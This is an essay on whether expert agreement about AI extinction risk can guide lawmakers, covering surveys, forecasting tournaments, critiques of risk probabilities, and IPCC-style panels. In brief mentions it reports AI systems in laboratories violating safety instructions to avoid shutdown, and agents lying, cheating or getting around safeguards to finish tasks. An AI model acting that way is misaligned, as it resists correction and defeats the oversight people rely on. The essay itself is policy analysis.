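In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from experts' agreement only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. Experts might instead agree by luck, because they share a prejudice, or because they have decided to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over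 the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation of expert agreement when three conditions hold together: the experts share basic concepts and standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion, and the experts come from diverse backgrounds, so that one group's bias is unlikely to explain the agreement. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

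Outsiders may struggle to check these conditions. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, what qualified third parties think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He warns that the number of people who agree is weak evidence if many of them are repeating a guru's opinion. Track records are more promising, because someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted.

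Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that experts who openly disagree on some questions are more credible where they agree, because conformity is then a less likely explanation for their agreement. AI researchers disagree publicly about probabilities, timing and regulation, so their broad agreement that safety research deserves more effort is unlikely to come from a reluctance to dissent. The argument doesn't apply to their probability estimates, because they disagree about those.

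### Skill, independence and incentives among AI researchers

AI researchers understand current systems, but many know little about the arguments for extinction risk. Only 47% of Field's respondents knew the problem of aligning AI with human values well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 23%, and for instrumental convergence it was 21%. (Field's summary describes the 21% as having "heard of" instrumental convergence, but his results show that they knew it at least fairly well, which explains the apparent conflict with his other figures.)

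Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. He also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence (AGI). Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because only 87 people got past the reading and a few minutes with one passage teaches people little. Still, it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

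Safety specialists know the arguments better, but they are less independent. Most of those in Field's sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that hosted his study. The AI Impacts respondents are more scattered, though many of them may have formed their first impression from the same few public warnings.

AI researchers do badly on Miller's requirement of shared concepts. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool and someone who thinks of it as an agent can agree that "catastrophic risks" deserve attention while imagining different catastrophes. Researchers do better on diversity when the claim is modest. In Field's survey, academics, industry engineers and safety researchers tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That agreement is more informative than the same level of agreement within one of these groups would be.

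Expert agreement that controlling AI is a serious problem has several kinds of evidence behind it. Theoretical arguments, experiments on current models and the Hugging Face break-in all suggest that people can lose control of AI systems, at least for a while. None of them shows that such a system could kill everyone, so agreement on extinction risk rests mostly on argument.

Experts can have incentives to overstate or understate the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all mentioned probabilities of roughly 10–25% in interviews, yet continued to build the technology. They may not fully believe their numbers, or they may believe that someone less careful would build it if they stopped, so their behaviour neither confirms nor refutes the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in the safety community, a high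 estimate can be a way to show commitment to the cause.

### The forecasting tournament

Track records are the hardest of Goldman's tests to apply to extinction. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions.

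Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups with participants of the same type, and later debated them with participants of the other type. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions about the distant future, which could not be scored in time, they rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

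The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of argument did little to close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says that the lasting disagreement would be puzzling if participants had patiently weighed the evidence, but less so if they had looked for confirmation of what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

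The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unrepresentative. Participants also blamed the format, and one complained that written comments, which often went a week without a reply, were a poor way to resolve complicated disagreements.

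By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
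| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, such as the fall in the price of clean hydrogen. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, as Condorcet would have expected, but it didn't clearly beat the rule.

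Later forecasts of AI progress have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close to the results on most of the benchmarks it examined. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low, partly because many forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

The AI experts were less surprised by progress than the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that their higher estimate of extinction risk is the better one, because the tournament found no significant correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk. The superforecasters' expectation of slower progress also explains little of the gap. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he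 would by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. Even if they had been certain of AGI by 2100 and had raised their extinction estimate in proportion, it would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.5%. Most of their disagreement with AI experts must therefore be about what happens after such systems exist, which no benchmark has tested yet.

A follow-up project in 2023 brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. Some apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be about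 when the harm would happen, or whether it would be total.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no estimate of this kind is reliable enough to guide public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

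The inductive route estimates risk from past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Insurers can choose which drivers count as similar, but the choice changes the estimate only modestly. Human extinction from AI has no comparable set of cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

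Even plentiful data may not help if the event is extreme enough. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. titotal advises against taking the estimate seriously, because the largest attack in the data is many orders of magnitude smaller than extinction, and a slight deviation from the pattern would change the estimate a thousandfold.

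The deductive approach starts from a theory of how the event would happen. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers can infer how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions that no equation describes. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison is itself a guess and doesn't show whether people could control AGI.

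Analysts also break the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this with four components, but it uses rough guesses because its authors knew of no expert estimates for them. Multiplying can also give the wrong answer if analysts ignore links between the steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six hurdles with a 50% chance of clearing each. But a candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next, and Trump won. Estimates of AI risk that ignore such links could be far too low, while other errors could make them too high.

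The third route is subjective judgement, where a forecaster can't fully explain her estimate but asks people to trust it because her earlier forecasts came true. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections correctly doesn't show she can predict extinction, just as it wouldn't persuade anyone to believe her if she announced that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event, and the other is just as good except that she never goes below 1%. If both forecast events of every degree of likelihood, their forecasts differ only for events less likely than 1%, and by no more than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion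 under another.

This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because researchers can check forecasts of rare events separately. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should see about ten of them happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will, and her error will be obvious. But the test would show only that she exaggerates the chances of rare events of that kind, not whether she also exaggerates the chance of extinction. The main objection is therefore the first one, that skill may not carry over.

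Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, which encourages high guesses. titotal describes how modesty can also lead to estimates that are too high. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it overconfident to put the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%, though the scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

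They acknowledge that forecasts might also be too low, but set this aside because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom should have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who must make the case, but it is not evidence of whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

If they had to trust one group, they say they would choose superforecasters, because domain experts have done worse in past research. The later check of the tournament's short-range forecasts doesn't support that preference, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts were less wrong about AI.

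### Replies in defence of the numbers

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call for policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will differ on what "negligible" means. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

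Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports the case for using numbers, even when they can't show which beliefs are true. Nobody would have noticed the problem if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" each time.

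Forecasts can also be useful because they change. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still confidently predicting peace. This is a good example of forecasters gathering scattered information. But these forecasters could watch troops assemble and find out within weeks whether they were right. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked in a similar way, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept their use, but forecasts of extinction offer no such feedback.

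A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a sharper objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, but this is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same kind of support that they demand from others. Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular rule would change the risk, but forecasters rarely say what precautions they assume. For climate change, analysts can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. Such a baseline is much harder to define for AI, because companies work on controlling it partly to make their products useful.

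Others argue that a precise estimate isn't necessary. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions. This argument removes the need to settle whether the chance is 5% or 20%, but it doesn't answer someone who puts it at one in a million, and the 1% needs a justification too.

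Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a legislature shouldn't treat a survey's 10% like an insurer's estimate of car accidents. But they go too far when they say that policymakers should ignore such surveys. If nearly all AI researchers had answered 0%, that would have been some evidence that the danger was fanciful, and their actual answers are some evidence that it is not. The surveys support that weak conclusion even if nobody can defend the exact numbers.

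### Disagreement in a young field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would be a mistake for lawmakers to treat experts' disagreement about the risk as a reason to relax until researchers have settled the matter. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such deep disagreement shows that the field is immature. Their example is the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the dangers of superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses them.

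In most fields, disagreement about the basics is a sign that the field is too immature to be very dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this isn't true of AI. When physicists still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near an atomic bomb, because building one required them to understand how it worked. AI developers can make their systems more powerful without understanding what happens inside them, and so without settling their disagreements. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to physicists who can make ever larger bombs without knowing why they explode. If some of those physicists warned of deadly radiation and others laughed at them, their disagreement would give people living nearby little reason to feel safe.

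This is a strong argument against taking comfort from disagreement. A lack of consensus would be reassuring only if researchers had to reach one before they could build something dangerous, and the steady growth in AI capabilities suggests that they don't. The bomb comparison is a less fair guide to the size of the danger, because everyone knows that bombs kill people, while the dispute about AI is partly over whether the systems would do anything comparable. Engineers have also built many useful things before scientists could explain them. Early steam engines are an example, and although some exploded, they didn't threaten humanity.

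If researchers understand AI too poorly to agree that it is safe, they may also understand it too poorly to be confident that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves. That is sensible advice for readers with time and some training, but a legislator with neither has to decide whom to trust, like Goldman's novice. The experts' disagreement gives her reason to distrust confident answers from either side.

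## The case for building broad agreement, and the risks of imperfect agreement

Experts who now disagree about AI risk could still produce agreed statements for legislators to use. Scientists in other fields have done this by reviewing the evidence together and negotiating a text. Some AI researchers want their field to do the same, and two official panels have already started. Even if experts never agree on the probability of extinction, they might agree on other claims that a law depends on.

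### What lawmakers would gain

Lawmakers need facts that they can use without redoing the science. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI researchers produce plenty of evidence but have no process for agreeing on what it means. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, enough for a senator's aide to find support for almost any bill. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises the research, but it records existing agreement, and Bommasani thinks the people writing it are already too busy to build more.

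Agreement might also make rules harder to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for the largest models, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Bommasani contrasts two vice presidents' speeches at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address the full spectrum of AI risk, while in 2025 J.D. Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. A new government would have less excuse to scrap a rule if experts whom both parties trusted had accepted the facts behind it. But climate policy suggests that this protection is weak, since the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice despite a much stronger scientific consensus on climate change than AI researchers have on any danger from AI.

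A broad process should also make it harder for one faction to speak for the whole field. A senator who picks three witnesses for a briefing largely determines what Congress hears. A company would find it harder to win rules its rivals couldn't afford if it also had to persuade academics, competitors and foreign scientists.

Technical standards depend on agreement most directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods those are. Until they do, a regulator will struggle to prove that a company used the wrong ones. Treaties raise the same problem between governments. Suppose the United States and China agreed to halt work on any model that could copy itself to other computers. If American scientists concluded from their test that a Chinese model could do this, and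 Chinese scientists concluded from a different test that it couldn't, each government could accuse the other of cheating.

These arguments are strongest for narrow technical claims, such as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. None of them requires experts to agree on how likely extinction is.

### Whether agreement can come in time

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to lead the work because it has a strong reputation and brings together more kinds of AI researcher than any rival conference. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He suggests starting with modest trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

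He expects some researchers to say that a scientific conference should stay out of politics, so he would limit it to questions that need scientific expertise, such as which tests to trust, and leave out whether governments should regulate AI at all. He expects others to say the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of joint work produced a consensus, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it.

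Money is a harder problem because NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, and many of the people who attend work for them. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But an organiser can replace a reviewer who is too close to an author, which isn't possible when the conflict involves a large part of the field.

Time is also short, and consensus can take decades to form. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon emissions would warm the planet in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. Its author is very worried about extinction from AI, but sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to base policy on speculative probabilities. Science is slow partly because it excludes weak evidence, much as a court ignores rumours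 about a defendant. The author thinks that governments that dropped this standard would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules.

The author is nevertheless hopeful, because events have settled some old disputes. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies have now done all three. Thousands of public examples also show agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards to finish a task. The author thinks scientists could agree in time on enough to justify serious technical standards, though on much weaker evidence than that linking tobacco to lung cancer.

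Rapid progress also makes findings outdated. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When it tried to study the tools of late 2025, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Scientists therefore seem able to agree on how current agents behave if they keep renewing that agreement. They are much less likely to agree on extinction, because the settled disputes concern existing systems and most of the remaining disagreement is about what far more capable systems would do.

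### How the climate panel agrees on a text

Most proposals for a consensus on AI take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, as their model. The IPCC does no research of its own. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments first agree on a report's outline, and governments and observer organisations nominate experts. Elected officers of the panel then choose the authors, aiming for a range of scientific views, countries and experience, and a balance of men and women.

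The authors write a first draft, and outside experts usually have eight weeks to comment on it. Governments and experts comment on the next draft. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Authors must identify opposing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. If significant differences remain, review editors must make sure an annex describes them, according to the IPCC (2024). The authors try to reach agreement through discussion and don't vote.

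They also use fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how much scientists agree on it.

This vocabulary would work poorly for extinction risk. A panel that adopted the median estimate of 10% from AI Impacts' latest survey would have to call extinction or severe disempowerment "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring. A panel on AI would do better to publish the experts' estimates and show how widely they vary.

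Governments accept the long report as a whole but approve its short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists can refuse changes that contradict the evidence. In March 2023, delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the latest synthesis report. *EcoWatch's How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message. The session ended 49 hours late, which led to complaints about a lack of inclusivity, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations.

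The benefit is that governments then share responsibility for the text. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed how these summaries change during approval, call this joint ownership a defining feature of the process. They found that government review generally makes the summaries longer. A minister whose delegation argued over every sentence can't easily dismiss the result as the work of foreign activists. Line-by-line approval of a report on AI could similarly commit the US and Chinese governments to the same facts, but both could try to remove sentences that embarrassed their own companies.

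### Two assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Neither makes rules, and UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel's work informs a regular discussion among governments, which began in Geneva in July 2026.

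| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on climate change | Summarise evidence on advanced AI and its risks | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses |
| Authors | Experts chosen by the panel's elected officers | 96 experts for the 2025 edition | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Role of governments in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate expert advisers | None |
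| Treatment of dissent | Opposing views in the text, remaining differences in an annex | Describes disagreements among experts | "Broad consensus", with no member bound to every point |
| Latest main report | 2023 | 2026 | July 2026 |

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report took no position on how likely people are to lose control of AI, so a legislator who reads it learns only that the question is open. It said that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others give it a modest probability but consider it severe enough to deserve attention.

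The UN panel was more definite about present systems. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Lawmakers could use these findings to support a rule requiring a tested shutdown capability, which needs no estimate of extinction risk. The executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but doesn't mention extinction or give a probability.

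The panel had full control over its text, so governments could not weaken it, but they also have less reason to feel bound by it. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so its government matters most to any treaty, and it opposed the panel before the panel had written anything. Two American scientists are still members, which may help their colleagues at home accept the findings.

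### Ozone and climate

Governments have acted before scientists agreed on everything. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected air currents or changes in the sun. Scientists were still disputing the cause of this "ozone hole" when governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later, scientists announced aircraft measurements that strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs.

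The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and to review the limits regularly as the science developed. In 1990 the members decided to phase these CFCs out altogether. They could tighten the rules quickly because they had already agreed to review them.

Scientific agreement still mattered. By 1987 most atmospheric scientists accepted that CFCs would eventually deplete ozone, and they mainly disputed how fast and whether CFCs had already caused the ozone hole. It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, had endorsed international limits in 1986. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they don't expect a substitute for it, and each government fears that a rival will gain an advantage by ignoring a limit.

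Climate change shows that even a strong consensus may not be enough. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) credits the IPCC's first report, in 1990, with helping to start the negotiations that led to the first climate treaty. But in 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that imposed limits on rich countries alone or seriously harmed the American economy. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Doubt about the science delayed action, but so did the cost of replacing coal, oil and gas, which scientific agreement could not remove.

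Agreement among scientists about AI risk would probably help most with measures that cost companies little, such as reporting incidents. A halt to AI development would threaten hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and governments would have to weigh scientists' agreement against that.

### Extreme outcomes that agreement hides

A group that publishes only what all its members accept tends to leave out the worst possibilities. If four experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%, the strongest warning they can all sign is that the chance is at least 0.1%. Adding a fifth expert can only weaken that warning or leave it unchanged.

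Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, and his colleagues saw something similar in the panel's 2007 report. Its summary projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the ocean faster, because scientists couldn't yet model the process well. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. In passages reprinted by the environmental magazine Grist, they point out that the upper limit was lower than in the previous report, although ice sheets had already begun to behave in ways the models didn't capture.

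In a letter recorded in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), scientists who had led the work called this criticism misleading. The summary did say in words that the ice might add more. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers remember a number in a prominent table and ignore the qualifications, and that people often cited the 59 centimetres without them. In an interview with Peck (2007), Oppenheimer gave the example of the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal.

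The same thing could easily happen with AI. Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel looking for common ground would naturally write about job losses and fraud instead. A reader might then take its silence about extinction as a finding that the risk is negligible.

Panels can correct this without giving up on agreement. Oppenheimer suggested asking smaller groups of experts for their own probability ranges under controlled conditions, and he and his colleagues proposed short special reports, perhaps by competing teams. The IPCC changed its approach in its 2021 report, which gave a likely range for sea level rise but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. A panel on AI could likewise publish the full range of its members' extinction estimates beside the points they agree on. Each estimate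 would need an explanation, because publishing the range would draw attention to outliers.

### Agreement produced by selection

Experts can also seem to agree because of how they were chosen. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 researchers in a field think AI might well cause extinction. A minister picks a panel of ten from the 100 best-known writers on the subject, 90 of whom hold that view. About nine of the panel's members will probably be worried. They may all be honest and well informed, but the panel will still make their view look about three times as common as it is in the field.

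Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. The climate scientist James Hansen recalled that colleagues who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and that scientists who played down the danger did better at getting research money. Hansen (2007) called this the "John Mercer effect". This is only his impression, and he admitted that it wasn't obvious at the time who was right. But if the effect is real, a committee of the most respected scientists would have underestimated the danger to the ice sheet.

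AI researchers face funding pressure in both directions. A grant-maker that wants to prevent extinction will tend to fund people who fear it, and a company that sells AI may prefer researchers who don't. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* gives a comparable hypothetical example, in which many kinds of study all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies have paid for every one of them. The evidence would look varied, but its conclusion could still be wrong.

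Choosing members through many different institutions and comparing the panel's views with a survey of the wider field both reduce the problem. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel are a weaker check on each other than they appear, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio led the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four of the panel's other 39 members contributed to the safety report's 2025 edition. The UN report also cites the safety report for the point that evidence about AI may come too late to act on.

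### Doubt as a product

The more lawmakers rely on consensus, the more an interested party gains by making experts appear divided. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry only needed to keep people unsure whether cigarettes were harmful, so it paid for research that pointed to other causes of disease. Opponents of climate policy later used similar methods.

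AI companies could do the same to delay a costly rule. But unlike the tobacco companies, some AI executives warn about the danger themselves, so outsiders can't assume that industry money always goes to the sceptics.

It would be unfair to assume that every sceptic is paid. Narayanan and Kapoor have published detailed arguments that anyone can check, and a panel that dismissed them as merchants of doubt would lose some of its best critics. It is better to require all experts to disclose their funding, and to ask dissenters what evidence would change their minds. Oppenheimer told Peck that he fully expected opponents of climate action to exploit any uncertainty the IPCC admitted. He thought scientists should admit it anyway, because they stop learning when they hide their doubts.

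### When a warning seems to fail

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and American health officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. President Ford gathered leading scientists and asked whether any of them opposed vaccinating the whole country, and nobody spoke. They thought a pandemic was possible, but the health secretary had already written to the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis, and the government stopped the programme in December. The loss of public trust is hard to measure, but critics of vaccination still bring up the episode.

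Warnings about AI could fail in the same public way. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton gave Congress about a year to create safeguards. If there has been no new law and no disaster by late 2027, many people will say he was wrong, although he never said a disaster would happen by then.

A warning that gives a low probability will usually look mistaken. Suppose an expert puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The expert gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade and the sceptic gives it 99.9%, so survival would favour the sceptic's estimate by a factor of only about 1.1 (99.9 ÷ 90), which is very weak evidence. Voters who remember only the headline would probably see survival as stronger evidence that the expert was wrong.

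Experts can protect their reputations by giving a probability with every prediction, and by predicting smaller events that people can check sooner, such as how often AI agents will escape from test environments in the coming year. A failed joint prediction would still embarrass everyone who signed it, while a range of individual predictions would leave some of them with a good record. A sound warning may also look mistaken if a government acts on it and prevents the disaster, because the government can't easily show that the disaster would have happened.

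### The cost of waiting

Lawmakers who wait for agreement may wait too long. The UN panel calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI systems could handle tasks three to eight times as long between editions of an annual report. Over the five years or more between major IPCC assessments, the length would double at least eight times.

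When the report came out, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to the United Nations. This was a politician's conclusion; the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Scientists could accept all its findings and still think that early rules would do more harm than good. A law based on a hasty agreement might require tests that soon became useless but that companies still had to pay for.

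A demand for expert consensus favours whoever is happy with the rules that apply until experts agree. If governments regulate only after experts agree that AI is dangerous, companies can keep building while the argument continues. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 would reverse this, because it calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Sceptics of the danger would then complain that a few stubborn scientists were holding up a useful technology.

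The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to act without full agreement. A government could start with modest duties and set dates for experts to review them. This works if the early stages of the danger are visible and leave time to respond, as they did with ozone. It would work less well if AI went from harmless to uncontrollable within months.

### Why a panel should publish its dissent

A panel can finish sooner if it doesn't insist on unanimity. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to doubt a group of scientists. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that discussion is better when it includes a minority that the others can't simply dismiss.

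They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position even though some of them still reject it. For example, a panel of 12 might examine whether current methods can keep an AI system from escaping its developer's control. If the panel announces that all 12 agree current methods can't, an outsider doesn't know whether anyone had doubts and kept quiet, as Ford's advisers may have done. If instead ten members agree, the other two can publish their reasons for disagreeing while confirming that the panel heard them fairly and that its conclusion should stand. The outsider then knows that the conclusion survived serious opposition and which arguments to ask about.

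Publishing a panel's disagreements, rather than requiring unanimity, would make manufactured doubt less effective. A company with a stake in the outcome can block a unanimous finding by winning over just one member. If the panel publishes its disagreements, that member can instead add a dissent, which readers can judge on its merits.

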